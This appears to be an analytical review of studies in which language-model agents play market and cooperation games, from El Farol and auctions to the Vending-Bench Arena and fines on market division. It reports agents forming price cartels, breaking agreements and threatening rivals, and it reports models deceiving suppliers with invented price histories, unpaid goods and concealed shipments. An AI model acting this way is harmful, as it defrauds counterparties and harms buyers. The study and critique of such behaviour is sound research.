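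The agents tended to do the opposite of what the agents they observed had just done. This is sensible for one agent, but if ten do it at once, the bar alternates between crowded and empty. Groups did worst when the links between agents formed two tight clusters joined by a single link. However, Ilami and Heydari had chosen the limit and described the bar as the attractive option because these settings produced swings in attendance. With other settings, the agents had all stayed at home, which resembles the failure in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*.

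In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), twenty GPT-4o agents came closer to the limit. The agents moved around a grid and could talk to their neighbours, and the bar became uncomfortable once 12 of them were inside. Attendance settled slightly above 12 in all ten runs. When the bar became crowded, the share of agents inside that chose to stay put in a given step fell from 76.5 to 42.4 per cent. Those who had been there longest were the least likely to leave. The prompt set no goal and awarded no points, so the experiment shows the model's default behaviour rather than how well it pursues a payoff.

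The most recent models have faced only the two-player version. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in single-round games without messages and told each player that the other was running the same model. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint payoff to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst symmetric equilibrium. In games where the players had to choose differently, several open models scored below −0.5, meaning the two copies usually made the same choice. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86.

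If two copies receive the same prompt and each independently picks the first of two options with probability p, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. This limit applies however intelligent the model is, so something must have distinguished the copies for them to score so high. Sinishaw and colleagues queried them as Player 1 and Player 2, and a model could use these labels to coordinate, for example by having Player 1 take the first option. But they also write that the players had no index to break the tie, so it is unclear how the better models coordinated. Repeating the test with identical prompts would help to settle this.

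In team games with four or more agents, most open models scored below the equilibrium when they had to share a resource. Two did well with two options, scoring about 0.5, but fell slightly below 0 with three. Sinishaw and colleagues left GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash out of the team games because of the cost, so it is not yet known whether current frontier models can share a limited capacity in larger groups.

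### Bidding for a share

Many resources can be split, so agents need not take all or nothing. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied the Kelly mechanism, which divides a resource such as network capacity in proportion to bids. If agent i bids xᵢ, all bids add up to X and the whole resource is worth V to the agent, its payoff is

V × xᵢ/X − xᵢ.

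Suppose two agents each have V = 2. In the Nash equilibrium, each bids 0.5, gets half the resource and earns 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but earns 0.9. An agent that raises its bid to about 0.35 while the other stays at 0.1 earns about 1.21, so keeping bids low is a cooperation problem, like keeping prices high.

Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that self-interested bidding always preserves at least three quarters of the greatest possible total value. Some value is lost when agents value the resource differently. If the whole resource is worth 2 to one agent and 1 to the other, giving it all to the first agent produces the greatest total value, 2. In equilibrium the first agent gets only two thirds, so the total is 5/3, or 83 per cent of the maximum.

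Lowering all bids by the same factor does not recover this loss, because each agent's share stays the same. It only reduces what the agents pay. In the example with equal values, the operator's income falls from 1 to 0.2. Yao and colleagues describe the low-bid outcome as the best for social welfare, but they count only the agents' payoffs. For an operator that needs the income, this outcome looks more like collusion between bidders.

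In three trials of ten rounds, two agents running Google's Gemini Pro lowered their bids and approached the outcome with the highest joint payoff. Their prompt stated that lower bids would leave the shares unchanged and save money, set the goal to "establish a low-bid cooperation state", and included advice to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. Because the prompt supplied so much of the strategy, the trials show that the model can carry out such a plan, but not that it would think of one itself.

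Agents told to maximise their payoff in the current round moved to the Nash equilibrium. Agents told to maximise their total over all rounds, but not given the advice, changed their actions very slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started. A long horizon was therefore not enough for reliable cooperation, although Yao and colleagues attribute cooperation to a long horizon together with a context in which both sides can gain.

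Larger groups also cooperated only when agents could see one another's individual actions. When agents saw only the total, they behaved erratically and did not approach the cooperative outcome, although the total is all an agent needs to calculate its own payoff. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models care about fairness. An equally good explanation is that it is hard to punish a culprit who cannot be identified, a problem Green and Porter analysed for firms.

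## Markets with messages, buyers and changing payoffs

The price table from the first section stays the same every day, whatever the sellers did the day before. Both sellers know the profits in it, they can only set prices, and nobody else makes decisions. In real markets, shops run out of stock, customers can't always tell whether they needed an expensive repair, and sellers can write to one another. Some newer experiments include these features, but each feature makes it harder to say what the agents should have done.

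### When today's sales change tomorrow's payoffs

In a stochastic game, the players' actions change a state, such as their stock, cash or reputation, and the state determines the payoffs in the next round. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced such games in 1953. If the other players' strategies are fixed, the value to a player of being in state s is

V(s) = max [π(s, a) + δ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)].

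The player chooses the action a that maximizes the expression in brackets. π is its payoff in this round, δ is the discount factor, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and the sum is over all possible next states. A repeated game is the special case with a single state.

Sellers' stock levels alone can reverse which price is the better choice in the price table. Suppose a seller earns 2 per unit at the high price and 1 per unit at the low price, and that buyers want 8 units in total at the high price and 10 at the low price. The cheaper seller first serves the buyers willing to pay the most, and sellers with equal prices share the market. These assumptions reproduce the table. Two sellers at the high price sell 4 units each and earn 8, two at the low price sell 5 each and earn 5, and a seller who alone charges the low price sells 10 and earns 10.

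Now give each seller 10 units that must last for two rounds:

| Round-one prices (A, B) | Round-one profits | Units left | Round-two profits | Total profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | 8, 8 | 6, 6 | 8, 8 or 5, 5 | 16, 16 or 13, 13 |
| Low, high | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 0, 16 | 10, 16 |
| High, low | 0, 10 | 10, 0 | 16, 0 | 16, 10 |
| Low, low | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 8, 8 | 13, 13 |

If A undercuts B in round one, A sells out and B, alone in the market in round two, sells 8 units at the high price. If both start low, each has 5 units left. A seller that undercuts in round two can then sell only those 5 units, so both do better with the high price. With 6 units each, "both high" and "both low" are equilibria of the last round, so the stock turns a cooperation problem into a coordination problem.

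If B charges high in round one, A earns at least 13 by charging high and 10 by charging low. If B charges low, A earns 16 by charging high and 13 by charging low. The high price is therefore better whatever B does, as long as δ is above 0.625. Neither seller has threatened the other, and both know the game ends after round two. A researcher who compared their prices with the original table would still conclude they were colluding.

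### Buyers who can't judge what they need

A car owner who pays for a new gearbox often can't tell whether a cheaper repair would have been enough. Economists call such services credence goods, because the customer has to trust the seller about what is needed. Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated such a market in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, with copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 acting as both customers and sellers.

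Four experts compete for four consumers. Each consumer is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and only the experts can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both kinds. Each expert posts a price for each treatment. Each consumer then chooses an expert, or stays out of the market and receives 1.6. A solved problem is worth 10 to the consumer, who pays even if the treatment fails.

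Erlei and Meub compared three sets of rules:

- In the free market, experts can leave a big problem unsolved, use the expensive treatment for a small one, or charge for the expensive treatment after using the cheap one.
- Under verifiability, consumers can see which treatment they received, so the expert has to charge the price posted for it.
- Under liability, the expert has to solve the problem but can still overcharge.

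Self-interested experts in the free market should always use the cheap treatment and charge the higher price. Consumers expect this, and competition brings that price down to 3. A consumer then gets 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2 on average, which is still better than staying out. The eight agents together earn 12 per round, half of what honest treatment would produce.

Verifiability should make experts honest. If an expert charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, it earns 1 either way and has no reason to choose the wrong treatment. Consumers can see this from the prices alone, so theory predicts that only experts with equal markups will attract customers. Total earnings then reach the maximum of 24. Liability leads to the same total, with a price of 5.

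In the one-shot version, Erlei and Meub ran 50 markets for each combination of rule and goal. The prompt gave the experts no goal, or told them to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the consumer, or to maximise the two sides' combined payoff. The table shows whether consumers entered:

| Experts' goal | Free market | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
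| None stated | None entered | All entered | All entered |
| Own payoff | None entered | None entered | All entered |
| Fairness | None entered | None entered | All entered |
| Combined payoff | Nearly all entered | All entered | All entered |

Liability was the only rule that kept the market active whatever the experts' goal. Experts told to maximise the combined payoff attracted consumers under every rule, but they set prices so low that they lost money.

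In the verifiability column, experts without a stated goal charged 4 and 7 on average. These prices give the cheap treatment the higher markup, so a consumer should expect to receive it every time and earn 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1, less than it would earn by staying out. All consumers entered anyway. Self-interested experts charged 5 and 9, which give equal markups, and no consumers entered. Staying out was the right choice, because those experts planned to cheat even though it gained them nothing. The consumers' mistake with the experts without a stated goal suggests that they looked at how low the prices were rather than at the experts' incentives.

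### Sixteen rounds with the same experts

Erlei and Meub then let the same agents play 16 rounds, with 15 markets per condition and without the liability rule. In half the conditions, consumers could recognise experts they had used before. Since all agents knew which round was last, backward induction predicts that this kind of reputation won't change what self-interested experts do.

Repetition brought the consumers back. In the free market with self-interested experts, almost none entered at first, but prices fell quickly and nearly all entered from round four onward. The experts didn't become more honest. Erlei and Meub compare the results with an experiment on people by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), which used almost the same market. In the table, "under-treated" means that the expert used the cheap treatment for a big problem:

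| Market and players | Consumers entering | Big problems under-treated | Consumer's average payoff | Expert's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Free market, no reputation** | | | | |
| People | 73% | 73% | 1.21 | 2.36 |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 77% | 100% | 1.61 | 2.04 |
| GPT-5.1, combined payoff | 100% | 6% | 6.23 | −0.82 |
| **Verifiability and reputation** | | | | |
| People | 93% | 36% | 2.59 | 1.90 |
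| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 100% | 99% | 2.91 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.1, combined payoff | 94% | 13% | 4.94 | 0.37 |

The two rules together halved under-treatment among people but made almost no difference to GPT-5.1 experts without a stated goal. A single sentence in the prompt about the combined payoff nearly eliminated under-treatment by the GPT-5.1 experts. The GPT-5.1 consumers also tended to choose the same expert. In most conditions, an expert with any customers had about three of the four, compared with about 1.5 among people. This is not very surprising, since all the consumers were copies of one model and saw the same prices.

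Consumers who could recognise self-interested experts in the free market earned an average of 0.87 per round, about half of what they would have received by staying out. Even so, 78 per cent of them entered in a typical round. They had the information to avoid an expert who had cheated them, but didn't use it.

The evidence on whether reputation raises or lowers total income is weak. Under verifiability, markets whose experts had no stated goal earned 242 over 16 rounds with reputation and 129 without, a difference Erlei and Meub report as highly significant. But the agents behaved almost identically in the two conditions. Nearly every consumer entered, experts under-treated nearly every big problem, and the average price differed by only 0.20. Judging from the payoffs, about 42 per cent of problems were big with reputation and 60 per cent without. Consumers in the reputation condition apparently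 had easier problems, which would explain most of the gap. Using the same list of problems in every condition would remove this source of error.

### Sellers who can send messages

Sellers who cannot communicate have to guess one another's intentions from prices. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) gave sellers a private channel to communicate. Stock exchanges use double auctions, in which buyers submit bids and sellers submit asks, the prices at which they are willing to trade.

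Agrawal and colleagues had five AI buyers and five AI sellers trade an unspecified metal for 30 rounds. In the main comparison, all ten agents ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A lot was worth 100 to every buyer and 80 to every seller, and each agent could trade one lot per round. At the end of each round, a program matched the highest bids with the lowest asks and set each price halfway between the bid and the ask. Sellers could send one message per round to all the other sellers, and the prompt didn't suggest using it to collude. The researchers ran ten sessions with messages and ten without.

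With messages, sellers asked for more, their asks became more alike over time, and their written reasoning contained more signs of coordination, as scored by another language model. But they earned less. The last two columns below are rough estimates calculated here from the average price and the sellers' total profit. The bottom two rows come from further sessions, in which sellers could also send messages:

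| Condition | Average price | Sellers' total profit | Trades (of 150 possible) | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 87.71 | 613 | 79 | 980 |
| Messages | 90.52 | 451 | 43 | 410 |
| Messages, monitored | 86.24 | 365 | 58 | 800 |
| Messages, pressure from the CEO | 96.26 | 378 | 23 | 90 |

Messages raised the average price by about 3 per cent and apparently cut the number of trades by nearly half. The sellers agreed to ask for more, but the buyers, who were also language models, often refused to pay. Each missed trade cost the buyer and seller a combined 20. The margins of error for price and profit overlap between the sessions with and without messages, so the evidence is stronger for changes in the sellers' asks and reasoning than for changes in their profits.

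The pressure came from a message in which the sellers' CEO threatened to decommission any agent without healthy profit margins. The message also said that management tracked the average price of completed trades. An agent that sold a few lots at a very high price therefore did well by this measure, even if the company earned less.

Agrawal and colleagues treat 90 as the competitive price and count anything higher as a sign of collusion. But each lot is worth 100 to every buyer and 80 to every seller, so at any price between 80 and 100, buyers want five lots and sellers offer five. All these prices are competitive equilibria, and 90 is the one that splits the gains equally. A price of 96 may result from collusion or from hard bargaining. The comparison between sessions with and without messages is better evidence about collusion because it doesn't depend on the choice of 90.

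### The same auction under different trading rules

Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, tested whether language models reach the competitive price when they have no private channel. They repeated an experiment on people that Vernon Smith published in 1962. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers each know only their own limit, which is the highest price a buyer can pay or the lowest a seller can accept. The limits run from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents, so supply meets demand only at $2.00, with six trades per round.

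Each model played ten sessions of five rounds. The table gives averages for the fifth round. Spread is the typical distance of prices from $2.00, in per cent, and efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the agents obtained:

| Traders | Trades | Average price | Spread | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 6 | 2.00 | 0 | 1 |
| People (Smith) | 6 | 2.03 | 3.5 | – |
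| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | 2.13 | 11.7 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | 2.24 | 28.1 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 1.82 | 15.6 | 0.67 |

People moved steadily towards the equilibrium over the five rounds. Of the three models, only GPT-5.4 mini, the least capable, did something similar. GPT-5.4 often completed only two or three trades per round. Its agents kept improving their offers by one cent and wouldn't accept the other side's price until the gap had almost closed. As a result, many rounds ended before they had traded. They could all have avoided this waste, although an agent that accepted a worse price sooner would have given up some of its profit on that trade.

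The trading rules help explain this behaviour. Suppose a seller asks for 92 and a buyer is willing to bid 94. Under the rules of Agrawal and colleagues, they trade at 93, regardless of who offered first. In the market of Struski and colleagues, the standing offer sets the price, so they trade at 92 if the seller's ask came first and at 94 if the buyer's bid did. Agents therefore gain by letting the other side offer first. The exchange also rejects any ask that isn't below the best standing ask, so a seller that wants to keep its place has to undercut, and undercutting by one cent costs it the least.

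Agrawal and colleagues list one-cent price cuts during a standstill as a possible signal between colluding sellers. Struski and colleagues saw the same cuts from sellers with no private channel, and saw buyers raise their bids by one cent in the same way. They argue that high prices aren't good evidence of collusion either, because language models may fail to reach the competitive price even when they aren't colluding. This fits Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, whose prices were mostly above $2.00. GPT-5.4's average was at or below $2.00 in four rounds out of five, so models without a private channel can miss the competitive price in either direction.

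The effect of the trading rules alone is still unknown because the two markets also differ in their models, numbers of traders and information. Running the sellers from one experiment under the rules of the other, with and without messages, would measure that effect. An auction that works well for people may be a poor choice for language models, and a result on collusion in one auction may not hold in another.

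### A year of running a vending machine

The agents in these markets could take only the actions the experimenter had listed. Vending-Bench, a simulation from the AI-agent testing company Andon Labs, gives them far more freedom. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. It starts with $500, manages stock, orders, prices and daily fees, and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom are dishonest. Because cash and stock carry over from day to day, this is a stochastic game, though far larger than the two-round example.

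In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. The July 2026 games included Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that the agents knew their competitors were AI systems but not which ones, because each used a human name. They could also complain to a simulated management, which never intervened.

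In one game, all three models were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and the others agreed. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Inc. Russia adds that Claude Opus 5 lost all its water sales overnight and matched the new price the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to management and asked for a penalty or disqualification.

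The sellers colluded explicitly rather than tacitly, but they had the same incentive to undercut each other as in the price table. GPT-5.6 Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin by charging one cent less, so the cut was profitable if it raised sales by more than 1.6 per cent. Claude Opus 5 matched the cut without going lower, which removed the advantage but didn't start a price war. The sellers had no way to make their agreement binding, so it depended on what they expected to lose later by breaking it.

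Claude Opus 5 broke 11 such agreements across all the games, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. These totals can't be compared without knowing how many agreements each model made. Inc. Russia reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six games, and a model that makes more agreements has more chances to break one. The totals also don't measure how much each breach mattered. When a cartel collapses, sellers lose and buyers gain, but a drop from $2.15 to $2.14 saves buyers less than half a per cent.

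Claude Opus 5 also made moves that do not fit in a payoff table, and an experiment that only let it choose a price would have missed most of them. It tried to divide the market by type of product. It also sold goods wholesale to its competitors, gave discounts to those that kept to its preferred retail prices, and threatened the others with a price war. TechRepublic reports that the model at one point recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later moved towards similar arrangements.

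### Newer models in the Arena

Collusion in the Arena depends on the model. In June 2026, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price-fixing in games against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a difference at least this large would appear about one time in ten.

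Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion among Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 in four games in September, but all three deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented agreed terms, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments. A score based only on how the sellers treated one another would have missed this deception and shown a clear improvement.

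Four games are too few to establish that these models don't collude. If they formed a cartel in one game out of three on average, there would still be a 20 per cent chance of seeing none in four games. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games, but if the three models were equally good, one of them would still win at least three a third of the time. GPT-6 Sol's average balance of $10,530, compared with $8,094 and $7,930 for the others, and its strong results when playing alone are better evidence that it is ahead.

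### What counts as failure without a known equilibrium

The Arena's main score, the final bank balance, is a poor measure of collusion. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports July balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Claude Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, or $17,600 in total. The three September models, which didn't collude, ended with about $26,600. They may have chosen better products, paid less for them or cheated their suppliers more successfully. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, a collusion index can separate the effect of high prices from these other sources of profit, because the researcher knows the Nash and monopoly prices. Nobody has calculated those two prices for the Arena, where the best price on any day depends on stock, cash, deliveries and everything the agents have said to one another.

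Without those benchmarks, it is also unclear which apparent failures are real. An agent that keeps its price high may be honouring a cartel, saving its last bottles for the weekend or not paying attention. The emails, unlike price records, can show that agents agreed on a price, but they can't show what the agents would have charged without the agreement. Inc. Russia reports that the researchers regard Vending-Bench more as a source of individual observations than as a basis for confident comparisons between models, and that the models knew they were in a simulation.

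These markets are closer to the work that firms might give to agents, and they have revealed behaviour that smaller games could not. To measure how often this behaviour occurs and what it costs, researchers could save a game just before a cartel forms and replay it many times, with the agents' email switched on in only half of the replays. The difference in what buyers pay would measure the effect of the messages, even if nobody can calculate the equilibrium. Researchers could also add messages to a stock game small enough to solve by hand, like the two-round example, where the high price in round one needs no agreement.

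## Rules that sustain cooperation or stop collusion

The sellers in the vending-machine Arena could make promises to one another, but no rule made them keep those promises. A market's operator can change that by enforcing agreements, fining agents, publishing their records or having the same agents interact repeatedly. Some of these rules help agents cooperate, and others aim to stop sellers from colluding. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four rules that help agents cooperate.

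### Four dilemmas played once

The experiment used four games in which all players do better if everyone cooperates, but self-interested players won't cooperate in a single round:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players earn 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A lone defector earns 3 and its partner earns nothing.
- In the public goods game, three players each keep or contribute one point. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.5 and divides them equally, so each player earns 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. A contributor gets back only half of its own point.
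- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both earn that number. Otherwise both get the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. Naming 4 against a 5 pays 6, and this temptation to undercut leads down to 2.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with a second, who decides at the same moment whether to share the returns. Investing and sharing pay 10 each. If the second player keeps everything, it earns 20 and the investor earns nothing. If neither cooperates, each earns 4.

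The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The prompt gave the options neutral names and told each model to maximise its own points. Every combination of models played three times.

Without any added rule, the newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated more often, in about half of its games but only about a fifth of its public goods games.

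### How each rule changes the equilibrium

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four rules can make cooperation an equilibrium, though repetition and reputation do so only if the game is likely enough to continue. Defection by everyone also remains an equilibrium under each rule, so the players still have to settle on the better one. Messages and shared signals can overcome a coordination failure, but they are not among the four rules because defecting still gives a higher payoff whatever the players say or see.

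Repetition can sustain cooperation through a grim trigger, where players cooperate until someone defects and then defect in every later round. In the experiment, another round followed with a probability of 0.8. By the usual formula, full cooperation requires a probability of at least 0.25 in the traveller's dilemma, 0.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game, and 0.625 in the trust game, so 0.8 was enough in all four.

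Under the reputation rule, players meet new partners each round and see what those partners did recently. A player that defects can expect its future partners to defect in return. However, a player that defects to punish a cheat also gets a bad record. Players can tell punishment from cheating if the record also lists what the partner's own past partners had done.

A mediator is a third party that plays for anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that all players know in advance. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects if only one does. Your payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma are then:

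| | Other delegates | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You delegate** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **You cooperate** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **You defect** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating never pays less than defecting, and it pays more if the other player delegates too.

A contract makes payments between the players depend on what they do. Suppose that a player who defects must pay the other 2 points. If A cooperates and B defects, the game pays them 0 and 3, and the contract changes this to 2 and 1. If both defect, the two payments cancel out:

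| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

A now earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever B does. Any payment above 1 would make cooperating the better choice, because defecting gains exactly 1 in the original game. If both players act on these incentives, they cooperate and neither has to pay. Both also have a reason to sign, since they would otherwise earn 1 each.

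The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each model proposed one and voted on all the proposals. The proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. The players then decided whether to delegate to the mediator or sign the contract, and a contract took effect only if all of them signed. Under this process, the models could choose a bad design. For example, if a mediator cooperates even when only one player delegates, the other player can exploit that cooperation.

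### Which rules worked

The table rescales average earnings so that 0 means everyone defected and 100 means everyone cooperated. The figures for each game are calculated here from the reported payoffs. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which successful models spread.

| Rule | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
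| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 | 99 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 | – |
| Mediator | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 | 100 |

Contracts did best on average, mainly because of their results in the public goods game. Repetition did best in the trust game, and contracts, mediators and repetition had similar results in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

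Comparing rules within a game is safer than comparing games, because the score measures different things in different games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game, it equals the share of cooperative choices. In the trust game, the players together earn 20 if the first one invests and 8 if it doesn't, so the score measures how often first players invested but not whether second players shared. In the traveller's dilemma, the score depends only on the lower number chosen, so one cautious player is enough to give a pair a low score. These differences may be why repetition appears to work so well in the trust game and so poorly in the traveller's dilemma, even though the trust game requires the most patience and the traveller's dilemma the least.

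Averages also don't show which models lose out under cooperation. With contracts in the public goods game, Qwen3 earned 1.78 on average, more than it would have earned under full cooperation. Claude earned 0.85, less than if nobody had contributed, though this estimate has a very wide margin of error.

A fifth game, the stag hunt, tested coordination. Two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, and neither gains by leaving the other, but a hunter who expects to be alone should hunt something smaller. The rules ranked in nearly the reverse of their earlier order. Players earned 3.67 out of 5 points without a rule, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with a mediator, 4.79 with repetition, and 4.89 or 4.96 with reputation. With contracts, GPT-4o and Qwen3 earned about 3.5 each, perhaps because negotiating payments complicated a game that needed none.

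### When partners change

Changing partners every round cut the average score from 59 under repetition, where agents kept the same partner, to 32 or 23 under reputation. Tewolde and colleagues reran the Prisoner's Dilemma with longer and shorter records and with different chances of another round. Repetition did better than reputation every time.

The models used the records poorly. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, as the theory requires. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet, so a good record brought little reward.

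Showing the fuller record lowered the score in all four games. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the extra information, or the way the prompt presented it, did more harm than good. The evidence is weak, because the fuller record did better in two of the five settings in further tests of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompt also nested histories inside other histories, which is much harder to read than a single partner's record. Changing partners may therefore be less harmful than the scores indicate if agents get a clearer summary.

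Agents that could see only their partners' own records scored higher when another round was less likely, which seems to contradict the theory. The scoring may partly explain this, because it gives later rounds less weight to reflect their lower chance of happening. The first three of the 15 rounds made up about two thirds of the score when the chance of another round was 0.7, and about a third when it was 0.9. If cooperation falls over time, the score will be higher at 0.7 even if the agents play identically in both cases.

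### What happens when successful models spread

Users will probably switch to agents that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory. They started with equal shares of the six models and, over 1,000 steps, increased the shares of those that earned more. This removed what little cooperation there was without a rule, but led to nearly full cooperation with repetition, mediators or contracts. They could not run the simulation for reputation, where a model's earnings depend on a whole group of changing partners.

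This means that selfish users would tend to choose cooperative models under these rules. But no model learned during the simulation, which only gave different weights to games already played. In the repeated public goods game, the score rose from 33 to 99 because the simulation selected models that cooperated well with one another. An operator that must admit every model should expect a score of 33, at least at the start.

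### Two firms that divide a market

Cooperation between sellers can harm buyers. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), Lin, Ojha and colleagues studied two firms that each decide how much to make of two products. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues built a test on this game in *Institutional AI* (2026), which describes the original game as follows. Each product sells for 100 minus half the total quantity on the market. One firm makes product A for 40 per unit and product B for 50, and the other firm's costs are the reverse. Each firm can make at most 100 units per round. The firms cannot exchange messages, but they see past results and keep notes.

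In the Nash equilibrium, each firm makes 46.7 units of the product that is cheaper for it to make and 26.7 of the other. Both products sell for 63.3, and each firm earns 1,444 per round. If the firms instead divide the market, each making 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800. A firm that also enters its competitor's market can earn 2,000 for one round, so dividing the market requires each firm to forgo that short-term gain.

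Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report that Lin and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 and found that the firms divided the market in all ten runs with these costs.

### A prohibition and a system of fines

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used three newer models: GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each played against a copy of itself and against each of the others, with 90 runs per condition.

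The first condition had no rule against collusion. In the second, the prompt prohibited coordinating quantities, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that a regulator might be watching. In the third, a program monitored the firms for simultaneous changes in output, unusually stable quantities, firms that specialised in one product and products dominated by one firm. The penalty for a first violation was a warning. Further violations led to fines of 35, 75 and eventually 100 per cent of a round's profit, and then to suspension from the market. Every round, the firms received a notice with their status and advice on how to restore it.

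The fines can make dividing the market unprofitable if detection is likely enough. With the costs above, a firm gains 356 per round from dividing the market, and a fine of 35 per cent of 1,800 is 630. If each round can lead to one such fine, the chance of being fined has to be at least 56 per cent to offset the gain. If the fine is 75 per cent, a 26 per cent chance is enough.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured collusion by assigning each run to a tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). The tiers depend on how much each firm specialises and how far one firm dominates each product, compared with the Nash equilibrium.

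| Condition | Average tier | Runs in tier 3 or 4 | Runs in tier 4 | Total profit per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.10 | 71% | 50% | 79,829 |
| Prohibition in the prompt | 3.02 | 69% | 44% | 76,711 |
| Monitoring and penalties | 1.82 | 24% | 6% | 66,815 |

The prohibition had almost no effect on average. It lowered the average tier for pairs of Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for pairs of GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60. Small differences in wording changed prices considerably in two-seller price games, so a differently worded prohibition might work better or worse. Penalties lowered the average tier in all six pairings of models.

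The program acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total. Reading the rules was evidently not enough to make the firms comply from the start.

### Whether the penalties helped buyers

The tiers measure how firms divide production, which can differ from what buyers pay. Applied to the costs and demand above, they give:

| Each firm's output (cheaper product, other product) | Price | Profit per firm | Tier |
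|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium (46.7, 26.7) | 63.3 | 1,444 | 0 |
| Both firms cut all output by 18% (38.2, 21.8) | 70.0 | 1,582 | 0 |
| Full division (60, 0) | 70.0 | 1,800 | 4 |
| Near-full division with high output (80, 5) | 57.5 | 1,438 | 4 |

Two firms that cut all their output equally can raise prices to the monopoly level without leaving tier 0. In the last row, the firms are in the most severe tier, although buyers pay less and the firms earn slightly less than in the Nash equilibrium. This case is realistic, since Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report that the firms in the original experiment often settled near 80 and 5 units.

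The profits raise the same doubt. In runs without a rule, the two firms together earned about as much as they would in 27.6 rounds at the Nash equilibrium. The original game lasts 50 rounds, and agents in the new test could look back over 30. If the runs lasted at least 30 rounds, the firms earned less on average than they would have by competing. The paper reports a "profit excess" of 26.6 for these runs, but this figure seems to compare a whole run's profit with the Nash profit of a single round.

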